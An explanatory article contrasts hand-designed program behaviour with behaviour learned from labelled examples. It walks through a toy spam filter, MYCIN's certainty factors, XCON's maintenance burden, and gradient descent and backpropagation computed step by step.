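# Machine learning from labelled examples compared with hand-designed behaviour

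## What is the difference between programming a behaviour and teaching it by example?

In supervised learning, people collect examples of a task, each paired with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts a program until its outputs match those answers. This is a form of machine learning, the field of programs whose performance improves with data. In the older method, a programmer works out what the system should do in each circumstance and writes it as rules, formulas or thresholds. Most online shopping carts and payroll systems still use hand-designed behaviour. Programs that recognise speech, translate or hold a conversation are now built mostly through training.

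An email filter shows both methods on one task. Suppose a programmer decides to look at only two things in each message: x1, the number of prize words it contains ("winner", "claim", "prize"), and x2, the number of names from the user's address book. Spam tends to be full of the first and short of the second, so the programmer writes one rule:

mark as spam if x1 > x2

That is the whole program, and anyone can read it and work out in advance what it will do with any message. It also relies on a guess that one familiar name makes up for exactly one prize word, which the programmer has no particular reason to believe.

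To teach the same task by example, the user sorts some old mail by hand. Four invented messages are enough to show the idea.

| Message | x1 | x2 | User's verdict | Result of the written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery notice | 4 | 0 | spam | spam |
| Lunch plans with two friends | 0 | 2 | not spam | not spam |
| Two friends on the school raffle | 3 | 2 | not spam | spam |
| Fake prize claim naming one contact | 5 | 1 | spam | spam |

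The written rule gets the raffle wrong. The programmer could patch it, but could also leave the exchange rate open, write the rule as

mark as spam if w1·x1 + w2·x2 > 0

and have a training procedure look for values of w1 and w2 that reproduce the user's verdicts. The hand-written rule is the case w1 = 1, w2 = −1. With w1 = 1 and w2 = −2, all four messages come out right. The two filters have the same shape, and a reader could follow either. They differ in where the number came from: the programmer's judgement in one case, the user's sorted mail in the other.

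### The basic terms

The two counts x1 and x2 are features, measured properties of the input that the system uses. The user's verdict on a message is its label, the desired output. Labels are the "supervision" in supervised learning. The sorted messages form the training set. Training determines the numbers w1 and w2, which are called weights or parameters. The model is the function from inputs to outputs that training produces, here the rule with its weights filled in. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares weights to knobs on a program and calls using a dataset to set them "programming with data".

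The filter's success on the four training messages is weak evidence that its weights are right, because other weights also fit them. If w2 changes from −2 to −4 while w1 stays at 1, the filter still reproduces every label. But given a new message with three prize words and one familiar name, the first version marks it as spam and the second lets it through. The four labels aren't enough to determine which is correct. Developers therefore keep back a test set of labelled examples that are not used to set the weights, and use it to measure generalisation, the model's performance on cases outside the training set. A model that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted.

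A neural network is a larger model made of similar parts. Each of its units computes a weighted sum, as the filter does, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers.

### What people still decide

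A learned filter contains a good deal of human judgement. People choose the data, assign the labels, pick the form of the model and decide when to stop training. They also define the loss, a number that training is meant to reduce, which measures how far the model's output is from the label.

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to catch individual signs of spam before he tried counting words instead (*A Plan for Spam*, 2002). His program used roughly 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones to compute how strongly each word indicated spam. For a new message, it combined the scores of the fifteen most informative words into one probability that the message was spam. The counts revealed signs he had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

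But Graham chose many of the filter's settings himself, often by trial and error. He decided what counted as a word and how rare a word had to be before the program ignored it. He assigned new words a spam probability of 0.4 and set the threshold for the whole message at 0.9. He also doubled every word count from legitimate mail, which made the filter more likely to let doubtful messages through. He argued that most users find losing a real letter an order of magnitude worse than receiving a piece of spam. More labelled mail would not have settled how to weigh these mistakes, since labels only show which messages are spam. In a system that trains by reducing a loss, the designer would put the same judgement into the loss, for example by counting a lost letter as ten errors.

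Labels reflect the judgement of whoever assigns them. Graham wanted each user to have two delete buttons, one for spam, so that each filter would learn its user's own idea of spam. In other tasks, these judgements can do more harm. If a company uses its past hiring decisions as labels to train a model to screen applicants, the model will learn whatever prejudice went into those decisions.

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000 and lost no legitimate mail. He filtered his own mail using probabilities calculated from his own mail, and he describes no separate test set, so the figures are better read as a report from practice than as a measure of how well the filter generalises.

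### Why teach instead of write?

The *Dive into Deep Learning* *Introduction* advises against machine learning when a programmer can devise a solution that works every time. It argues for learning in tasks that people can do but cannot spell out as rules. For example, a phone that listens for its wake word receives about 44,000 measurements of sound pressure a second, and no programmer knows a rule that reliably determines from them whether someone said the word. Any programmer can hear the word, though, and so can label recordings for a program to learn from.

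The mathematician Alan Turing had made a different argument, about labour, in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wanted a machine that could play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the human. He guessed that playing well would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage, and he wrote around a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. This assumes that they work every day of the year (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10^9).

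The estimate is rough, because it rests on a guess about the brain's storage capacity and on one man's working speed. But writing a behaviour by hand does take longer the more there is to write, and Turing concluded that a faster method was desirable. He proposed to program a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that there would be little to program. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. As a first approximation, Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much effort as educating a human child. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, preparing data and some kinds of further training still take large amounts of human labour.

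Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine governed by fixed rules could change its rules by learning. He answered that the rules which change are lesser ones, valid only for a time, and offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In the email filter, learning changes only the weights, while the hand-written program that adjusts them stays the same. Turing accepted that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the machine.

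### Training as a kind of programming

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, compared the two approaches in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary software, which he calls "Software 1.0", a person writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the machine runs. In Software 2.0, the source code is a dataset that defines the desired behaviour and an architecture that sets the network's form but leaves its weights blank. Training acts as the compiler, and the finished network is the binary. Typical networks at the time had millions of weights, far too many to set by hand. When a network fails on a rare case, developers add labelled examples of that case and train it again. Karpathy therefore expected programming teams to split into a large group that edits datasets and a small one that maintains the training code.

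This describes who does what well, but the word "compile" is loose. Source code already determines what the program will do with every input, and a correct compiler preserves that. A dataset determines much less. The four emails above could equally well produce a filter with w2 = −2 or one with w2 = −4. Which one a developer gets depends on the loss, the starting weights and when training stops, so these would have to count as source code too.

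Programmed and learned behaviour also differ in how they can be repaired and what can be proved about them. The essay *AI Is Not Software* points out that the instructions in ordinary software entirely determine how it fails, and a person with access to the source can change the faulty part. A developer who adds twenty raffle emails to the filter's training set, however, shifts weights that apply to every message, so the correction may also change how the filter treats lottery notices. The 2020 essay *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* separates programming from training on the grounds that, with enough patience, one can prove that an ordinary program matches its specification. The examples used in training specify the correct behaviour only for the inputs they include.

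Karpathy acknowledged some of this in 2017, when he warned that networks can fail silently by adopting biases in their training data. In a restatement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he emphasised objectives rather than datasets, with people specifying what counts as success and the computer searching for a network that achieves it. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* says that the old software easily automates what people can specify, while the new software easily automates what they can verify. The article also raises the fair objection that verification may be harder than training. Its example is an AI-written biography of the software developer Tim Bray, which contained many subtle errors that only Bray would have caught. Spam is easier to verify because the user can look at the message and decide.

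### From written to learned

The difference between programming a behaviour and teaching it by example is a matter of degree. The rule x1 > x2 is at the programmed end, because a person chose both the features and the way to combine them. In the filter with open weights, a person still decided that prize words and familiar names matter, but training determined how much. Graham's filter learned more from examples, since he chose only the kind of feature, words, and used counts to determine which words mattered. A developer can leave even more to training by giving a neural network the raw characters of each message without naming any features.

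Image recognition shifted from hand-designed features to learned ones. *Software 2.0* recounts that engineers used to design the visual features and add a little learning at the end. Networks trained on large datasets then produced better features, and by 2017 researchers had begun to automate the search for architectures too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the first layers of such a network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. No one codes these features by hand, but the fewer assumptions the designer builds in, the more examples training needs.

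Even the systems that rely most on training include hand-written parts. ChatGPT, for example, combines several trained models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. It is therefore useful to ask, for most current products, which parts people wrote and which were learned in training.

Training does not always use labels. In supervised learning, each input is paired with a desired output from a person, a record or another model. In next-item prediction, the answer comes from the data, since the model receives the opening of a passage and the target is the word that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a reward, which is a score for how good that output was. Developers of today's large models usually combine all three. They start with next-item prediction on enormous collections of text, continue with supervised fine-tuning,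 which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and then apply rewards based on human preferences or on checkable answers in fields such as mathematics.

Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. This limit hardly matters for the email filter, because with two possible answers "wrong" reveals the right one. For a translated sentence, "wrong" rules out only one of many possible sentences, while a label supplies the whole translation.

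## How does hand-written behaviour work, and where does it fall short?

The hand-written spam filter is a single comparison. For a harder task, a programmer can write hundreds of rules that each cover a small part of the problem, plus a separate program that decides which to apply. This is called a rule-based system, or an expert system if the rules encode a specialist's knowledge. One of the best documented is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise physicians on bacterial infections. Physicians often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work from partial and uncertain evidence. It started with about 200 rules and grew to about 500.

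### From a goal back to the facts

van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one rule both as code and in English. It concerns an organism grown from a patient's sample. If the organism is Gram-negative (it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), has the shape of a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is an expert's judgement.

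Nothing in the rule fixes when the program should try it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two strategies. In forward chaining, a program starts from the data: given A, and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it concludes B and then C. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from the question and looks for rules that could answer it, then for the facts those rules need. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, follows the opening of a consultation:

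1. The top rule recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it, so the program has to find out whether there is one.
2. Another rule concludes that an organism requires treatment if it is causing significant disease. The program asks the physician whether the laboratory has grown any organisms, and then has to establish whether each one is significant.
3. Five rules bear on significance. According to one, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so the program needs to know where the sample came from.
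4. No rule draws conclusions about where a sample came from, so the program asks the physician.

If the physician answers "blood", the program finds blood in its list of sterile sites, concludes that the organism is probably significant, and returns to the question of treatment. If an answer makes one of a rule's conditions false, the program drops that rule and skips its remaining questions. A physician who doubts that a question matters can type WHY to see the rule behind it.

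### Adding up uncertain evidence

MYCIN stored every fact and every rule with a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In Shortliffe's example, three facts about an organism have different factors: it is Gram-negative (1.0), it is a rod (0.8) and it needs oxygen (0.6). Under a rule with a factor of 0.8, an organism that meets these three conditions belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The program multiplies the lowest of the three factors, 0.6, by the rule's own factor, which gives the conclusion a factor of 0.48.

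Suppose that a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5. MYCIN combined two positive factors X and Y by the formula

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

which here gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The second rule removes half of the doubt that the first one left. The order of the two rules makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1.

What the numbers meant was less clear. The Stanford group at first tried to derive them from probability theory. On that reading, the factor for a hypothesis h given evidence e is roughly

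(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

or the share of the initial doubt about h that the evidence removes. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine the numbers. A small calculation gives an idea of the difficulty. Take two pieces of evidence, each with a factor of 0.6, that are independent of each other both when h is true and when it is false. If h had a probability of 0.5 to begin with, probability theory gives a combined factor of about 0.88. If it began at 0.1, the answer is about 0.96. MYCIN's formula gives 0.84 in both cases, because it takes no account of the starting probability.

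The project's retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, concedes that the theoretical justification was flawed and that the factors mixed the likelihood of an infection with the importance of treating it. In practice, these flaws did the program little harm. Experts needed only four or five degrees of strength and could ignore the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

### How good was the advice?

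In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. The program, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that some came from a program.

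| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The raters scored MYCIN highest, but it beat the best of the Stanford specialists by only two ratings out of 80. The study found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but this shows only that they were not all equally good, which is a weak claim when one of them was a student who scored 30%. The safer conclusion is that MYCIN performed at about the specialists' level on these cases, since the result does not establish that it was better.

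The raters also disagreed. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four raters had made the same choice, but the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked the advice unacceptable. A score of 65% therefore reflects differences of opinion among experts as well as errors.

Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the program's thoroughness, since it always considered a rare disease once someone had entered it. In five of the seven instances where a human prescriber missed a treatable organism, the disease was tuberculous meningitis. A subtle clue to that diagnosis was that headache and other symptoms had lasted a week before admission. The team had originally intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the program's medical rules in 1978.

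### XCON, a rule-based system at work

XCON was a rule-based system that entered daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. DEC's customers ordered their machines as lists of components, and some lists left out essential parts or combined parts that did not work together. Technical editors checked each order by hand and wrote assembly instructions, which held up production, and many attempts to automate the work had failed. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON and delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. It completed and checked orders and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets.

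By the time XCON had 2,500 rules, it was configuring every VAX-11 computer that DEC built in the United States. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, who worked at DEC, calls it an integral part of manufacturing. He gives no figure for the savings, but DEC had seen earlier attempts fail and now relied on the program for a whole product line.

The DEC engineers who were to maintain the expert system mostly had no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

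Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to modify, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor.

Some of this work would have arisen with any method, because DEC kept bringing out new components and a trained system would have needed new examples of correct configurations to keep up. The growing difficulty of each change is a stronger argument against written rules, because it means past work made future work harder.

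### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The program that applies the rules is fairly easy to reuse. The Stanford group removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN, called what remained EMYCIN, and added 170 rules about engineering to produce an adviser on the structural analysis of objects such as aircraft wings. Getting the knowledge was the slow part. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, describe a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", meaning that an expert system cannot perform until someone has put the specialist's knowledge into a form the program can use.

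Experts often cannot state what they do. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how the Stanford group built its rule sets, says the hardest step is helping the expert structure the subject. The vocabulary an expert uses to explain the field to a novice is probably inadequate for solving hard problems in it. The programmer who interviews the expert knows less about the subject, so misunderstandings are likely.

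MYCIN's developers made progress by working from cases. The expert proposed a rule, the programmer added it and reran old cases, and the expert then tried new ones until something went wrong. The group found that a specific failure focused the expert's attention well. Some experts told van Melle's group that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. The experts still seem to have found it easier to recognise a wrong answer than to write down in advance the rule that would prevent it, and labelling relies on the same ability to recognise wrong answers.

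Hand-written rules also fail when their developers miss an exception. One MYCIN rule treats a Gram-negative rod in the blood as suggestive evidence of *E. coli* if the organism entered through the urinary tract and the patient has had neither a genitourinary procedure nor treatment for cystitis. Each exclusion is easy to write once someone has thought of it, but the program cannot detect a missing one, so the developers have to foresee it or wait for a case to go wrong.

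Finally, rules interact. The Stanford group had hoped that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but had to qualify that hope. *Knowledge Engineering* shows a user entering a rule that gives *Bacteroides* a factor of 0.9 if an organism is a Gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and entered through the gut. Any such organism also satisfies the 0.6 rule described earlier. If both rules ran and the evidence was certain, MYCIN's formula would give 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96. But the 0.6 rule adds no new evidence, because the 0.9 rule already covers the stain, the shape and the growth without oxygen.

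*Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that nothing in MYCIN prevented this double counting. The people writing the rules had to watch for overlaps and adjust the numbers, and remember that the program ignored conclusions with a factor of 0.2 or less. Two rules that each gave *Streptococcus* 0.1 would together produce only 0.19, so the program would ignore it without further evidence. The right number for a new rule therefore depended on which other rules existed.

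This gets worse as the rule set grows. A set of 500 rules contains about 125,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains more than 19 million. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, and software can find some of the pairs that are related. EMYCIN, for example, compared each new rule with existing ones on the same subject and reported direct contradictions. It could not detect when two differently worded conditions shared a medical cause, so a physician still had to find those cases.

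### A rule for "cat"

MYCIN's rules refer to rods and Gram stains, but the program had no access to the microscope slide. Someone in a laboratory looked at the organism and a physician typed ROD, so people had done the hardest part of seeing before the first rule ran. A program that recognises cats in photographs has to do that part itself.

Suppose the photograph is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A black cat sits in front of a pale wall, with its ear tips in row 20, at columns 30 and 60. Writing p(row, column) for the brightness of a pixel, a programmer might try:

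cat if p(20, 30) < 60 and p(20, 60) < 60 and p(20, 45) > 150

This rule checks three pixels for two dark points with a light gap between them. In this photograph, the dark points have brightness values of 40 and 45 and the gap has a value of 200, so the rule works. If the cat moves ten columns to the right, the pixel at column 30 shows the wall and the rule fails. If the cat stays still but the light dims by a third, the wall's brightness falls from 200 to 133 and the rule also fails. A white cat in front of a dark curtain fails all three tests.

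The programmer can fix each of these problems. Comparing the pixels with each other instead of with fixed numbers handles the dimmer light, and accepting contrast in either direction lets the program recognise the white cat. To allow for movement, the program can look for the pattern at every position, in ten sizes and at 36 angles. But that means checking as many as 3.6 million placements in one small photograph, and with so many chances, two fence posts against the sky will eventually match. Requiring whiskers and eyes would exclude the fence, but also any cat seen from behind.

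Patches can't fix a rule that detects cats by checking pixel values, because no single pixel value has much to do with whether there is a cat. Two photographs of the same cat can differ at nearly every pixel, while a photograph of a fence can match one of them at every pixel the rule checks.

A rule in MYCIN's style could treat pointed ears, whiskers and fur as strong evidence that an animal is a cat. To apply it, backward chaining would need another rule for finding pointed ears among 10,000 brightness values, which is much the same problem as finding a cat. Without that second rule, the program would have to ask the user whether the animal has pointed ears. Hand-designed visual features, such as edge detectors, made the problem easier but did not solve it.

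All three parts of the bottleneck are most severe in image recognition. As with a phone's wake word, people can recognise a cat but cannot describe how in terms of the raw measurements. The exceptions include every pose, background and kind of light, and each patch changes which images the others accept. *Knowledge Engineering* suggested that learning from large collections of records might automate much of knowledge acquisition, if the records used terms adequate for solving the problem. Hospital records contain terms such as "fever", but a photograph contains only brightness values, so a system that learns from photographs also has to learn the intermediate terms.

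### When to write the rule anyway

MYCIN and XCON succeeded on problems with clear boundaries. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends MYCIN's approach for narrow problems in which the answer comes from a fixed list and a limited vocabulary can describe every case. Writing the behaviour by hand is still sensible in three situations within such boundaries.

Hand-written behaviour works well when people already know the rule. Payroll software in the United States withholds 6.2% of an employee's wages for Social Security, up to an annual limit. A developer could train a model on old payslips, but it would at best approximate a formula that the government publishes. The model would also go wrong when the limit changed, whereas a developer can update a hand-written rule by changing one number.

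Hand-written rules are also useful when examples are scarce. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II, which estimates how soon another aircraft will reach its closest point. It tells the pilots to climb or descend when that time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude. Near-collisions are too rare to provide a large set of labelled examples. Simulation can make up for some of the shortage. For a newer system, ACAS X, a computer worked out the best advice from a probabilistic model of encounters, but people still had to write the model and decide how to weigh a false alarm against a collision.

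Third, hand-written behaviour works well when the requirement is exact. A railway interlocking is the system that prevents signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. A model that set the signals correctly 99.99% of the time would be unacceptable, and a test set could not show that it never failed. An interlocking's written logic covers a limited number of signals, points and track sections, so engineers can check that it meets the requirement in every combination of their states, including ones that have never occurred.

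## What happens when a system is trained on labelled examples?

The email filter with open weights has two numbers to find, and a patient programmer could find them by trying combinations. A neural network may have billions of weights, which rules out trial and error, so developers train nearly all such networks by gradient descent. A computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure is a loop:

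1. Draw one or more labelled examples from the training set.
2. Run the model on them with its present weights.
3. Compute the loss by comparing the outputs with the labels.
4. Compute the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight.
5. Change the weights by a small step against the gradient.
6. Repeat from the first step, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the results no longer improve.

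Afterwards the developers measure the model on examples that played no part in the loop.

The average training loss is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(Xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, and Σᵢ means adding up over all of them. Xᵢ is the whole input of example i (for an email, both of its counts) and yᵢ is its label. The letter w stands for all the weights together, f(Xᵢ, w) is the model's output, and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The change in the fifth step is

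w ← w − η∇L(w)

The arrow means "replace the old value with". ∇L(w) is the gradient at the current weights, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a number the developer chooses to set the step length. The minus sign is there because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

### Two emails by hand

The earlier filter gave a plain verdict, spam or not spam. The number of wrong verdicts makes a poor loss for gradient descent, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves every verdict as it was. The gradient is then zero and gives no direction. A logistic unit gets round this by turning the weighted sum into a probability:

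z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As before, x1 counts prize words and x2 counts familiar names. The bias b is another adjustable number, which shifts the sum by the same amount for every email. The output p is the estimated probability of spam, which rises with z and equals 0.5 when z is 0. The loss on one email is −ln p if the user marked it as spam and −ln(1 − p) if not. When p is 0.5, the loss is 0.693 whether or not the email was marked as spam. A confident mistake gives a much larger loss, such as 4.6 for a legitimate email with p = 0.99.

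For a spam email, the loss changes with p at a rate of −1/p, and p changes with z at a rate of p(1 − p). Multiplying these gives the rate at which the loss changes with z, which is p − 1. For a legitimate email, the same calculation gives p. With y = 1 for spam and y = 0 for legitimate mail, both results equal p − y, the output minus the label. Since z changes with w1, w2 and b at rates of x1, x2 and 1, the gradient is (p − y)·x1 for w1, (p − y)·x2 for w2 and p − y for b.

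Both weights and the bias start at 0, and η = 1. The first email contains two prize words and one familiar name, and the user has marked it as spam. With z = 0, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The error p − y is −0.5, so the gradient is −1.0 for w1, −0.5 for w2 and −0.5 for b. Subtracting the gradient gives weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. The same email now has z = 3 and p = 0.953, which is close to the label of 1.

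The second email is legitimate and contains one prize word and three familiar names. It also has z = 3 and p = 0.953, but this prediction is badly wrong, so the loss is 3.05. The gradient is 0.953 for w1, 2.858 for w2 and 0.953 for b.

| | w1 | w2 | b | p, first email (spam) | p, second email (legitimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first email | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
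| After the second email | 0.047 | −2.358 | −0.453 | 0.062 | 0.001 |

Training on the second email undid what the filter had learned from the first. The filter gives the spam email only a 0.062 probability of being spam, much worse than the 0.5 it started with. It uses the same three numbers for both emails, and the three familiar names in the second email tripled that email's effect on w2.

### Small steps, batches and repeated passes

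The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights and may be misleading further away. With η = 1, the second step lowered p for the second email from 0.953 to 0.001, much further than was needed to classify it correctly. With η = 0.1, p for the first email rose from 0.5 to 0.574 after the first step and fell to 0.489 after the second, slightly below where it started.

Repeating the small steps makes up for this. After ten passes through the two emails at η = 0.1, the spam email has p = 0.63 and the legitimate one has p = 0.21, so the model classifies both correctly. Large steps are faster here, reaching 0.89 and 0.03 after the second pass at η = 1, because the same weights can easily fit both emails. But when thousands of examples require conflicting changes, large steps shift the weights sharply towards fitting whichever example came last.

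Averaging the gradient over a batch of examples before updating the parameters also helps. For the two emails at the start, the average gradient is −0.25 for w1, 0.5 for w2 and 0 for b, because the two gradients for b cancel out. A step at η = 1 then lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.472, and the next lowers it to 0.341. Neither email's loss rises above its starting value. However, each step requires the model to process more examples.

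In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper that made this way of training networks widely known, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe changing the weights either after every case or after adding up the gradient over the whole training set. The first option needs no memory for the accumulated gradient, but they chose the second. They also added a fraction of the previous change to each new one, a technique now called momentum. With a fraction of 0.9 and a constant gradient, the steps build up to ten times their original length, while changes that alternate in direction largely cancel.

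Today's developers use batches that are large but still a tiny part of the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. The developers trained the smaller base model, with 7 billion weights, on batches of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens took about 1.5 million updates. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell to a tenth of that by the end, so late batches moved the weights less than early ones.

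Training can become unstable at this scale. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. The loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and going back to an earlier copy of the weights helped only for a time. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few of the network's many specialised parts. Capping those values and choosing the parts with a slightly older copy of the weights kept training stable, though DeepSeek admits that it has no full theory of why. Payroll software has no counterpart to this, which is one small reason why people find the path of training hard to understand.

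### Why one unit is not enough

More passes through the examples can't help if no setting of the weights classifies them all correctly. Suppose the filter looks at two signs, where x1 is 1 if the sender's displayed name is the user's bank and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 if the address belongs to the bank and 0 otherwise. Real bank mail has both signs and ordinary mail has neither. The user marks a message with exactly one sign as spam, because its name and address don't match.

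A single unit would need z to be positive for the two mismatches and negative for the other two cases:

w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0

b < 0 and w1 + w2 + b < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. On a graph, the spam cases sit at opposite corners of a square, and no single straight line separates them from the rest (Ma, 2025, *Goodfellow Deep Learning*). Schmidt-Thieme, in *Deep Learning*, treats the four cases as a training set and uses the average squared error as the loss. A plain weighted sum minimises that loss by outputting 0.5 for every case, which does not distinguish spam from the rest.

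Two hidden units between the input and the output solve the problem. "Hidden" means that the training data contain no labels for what these units should compute. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
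| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h1 counts the signs, and h2 is above zero only when both are present. The output y subtracts h2 twice, which cancels the count in that case. The ReLU is essential because without it, h1 and h2 would be weighted sums of the inputs, so y would be too, and the whole network would be equivalent to a single unit.

A person can work out these weights with a little thought, so they can be designed by hand, just like the rule x1 > x2. Nobody could work out the weights for a network whose input is a photograph, so training has to find the hidden weights too, even though no label gives the right value of h1 or h2.

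### Backpropagation

Backpropagation finds the gradient for hidden weights by applying the chain rule of calculus: if a affects h and h affects z, the rate at which z changes with a is the product of the two separate rates. Take a network with one hidden unit, and leave out the biases to keep it short:

a = u1·x1 + u2·x2

h = ReLU(a)

z = v·h

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The forward pass computes these in order. The backward pass starts from the loss and works towards the input, using the symbol ∂ℓ/∂a for the rate at which the loss changes with a:

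1. At the output, ∂ℓ/∂z = p − y, as in the single unit.
2. z changes with v at a rate of h, so ∂ℓ/∂v = (p − y)·h. This is the gradient for the output weight.
3. z changes with h at a rate of v, so ∂ℓ/∂h = (p − y)·v. This serves as an error for the hidden unit, which has no label of its own.
4. ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and blocks a negative one, so ∂ℓ/∂a equals ∂ℓ/∂h if a is positive and 0 if a is negative.
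5. a changes with u1 at a rate of x1, so ∂ℓ/∂u1 = (p − y)·v·x1 when a is positive, and u2 works the same way with x2.

For example, the first email has x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and the label spam. If the weights start at u1 = 0.5, u2 = −0.5 and v = 1, then a and h are 0.5, p is 0.622 and the loss is 0.474. The error p − y is −0.378, which gives gradients of −0.189 for v, −0.755 for u1 and −0.378 for u2. A step at η = 0.1 changes v to 1.019, u1 to 0.576 and u2 to −0.462. This raises the email's p to 0.669 and lowers its loss to 0.403.

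In a larger network a hidden unit usually feeds several units in the next layer, and its error is the sum of what comes back from each. The computer repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. One forward and one backward pass give the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Without backpropagation, a developer could change one weight slightly, run the model again, measure the change in loss and repeat this for every other weight, but a network with a billion weights would need about a billion runs for a single training step.

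The starting weights matter more than they did for the single unit. If u1, u2 and v all started at 0, h and every gradient in this small network would be 0, so the weights would never change. In a network with two hidden units, units that started with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this by starting with small random weights.

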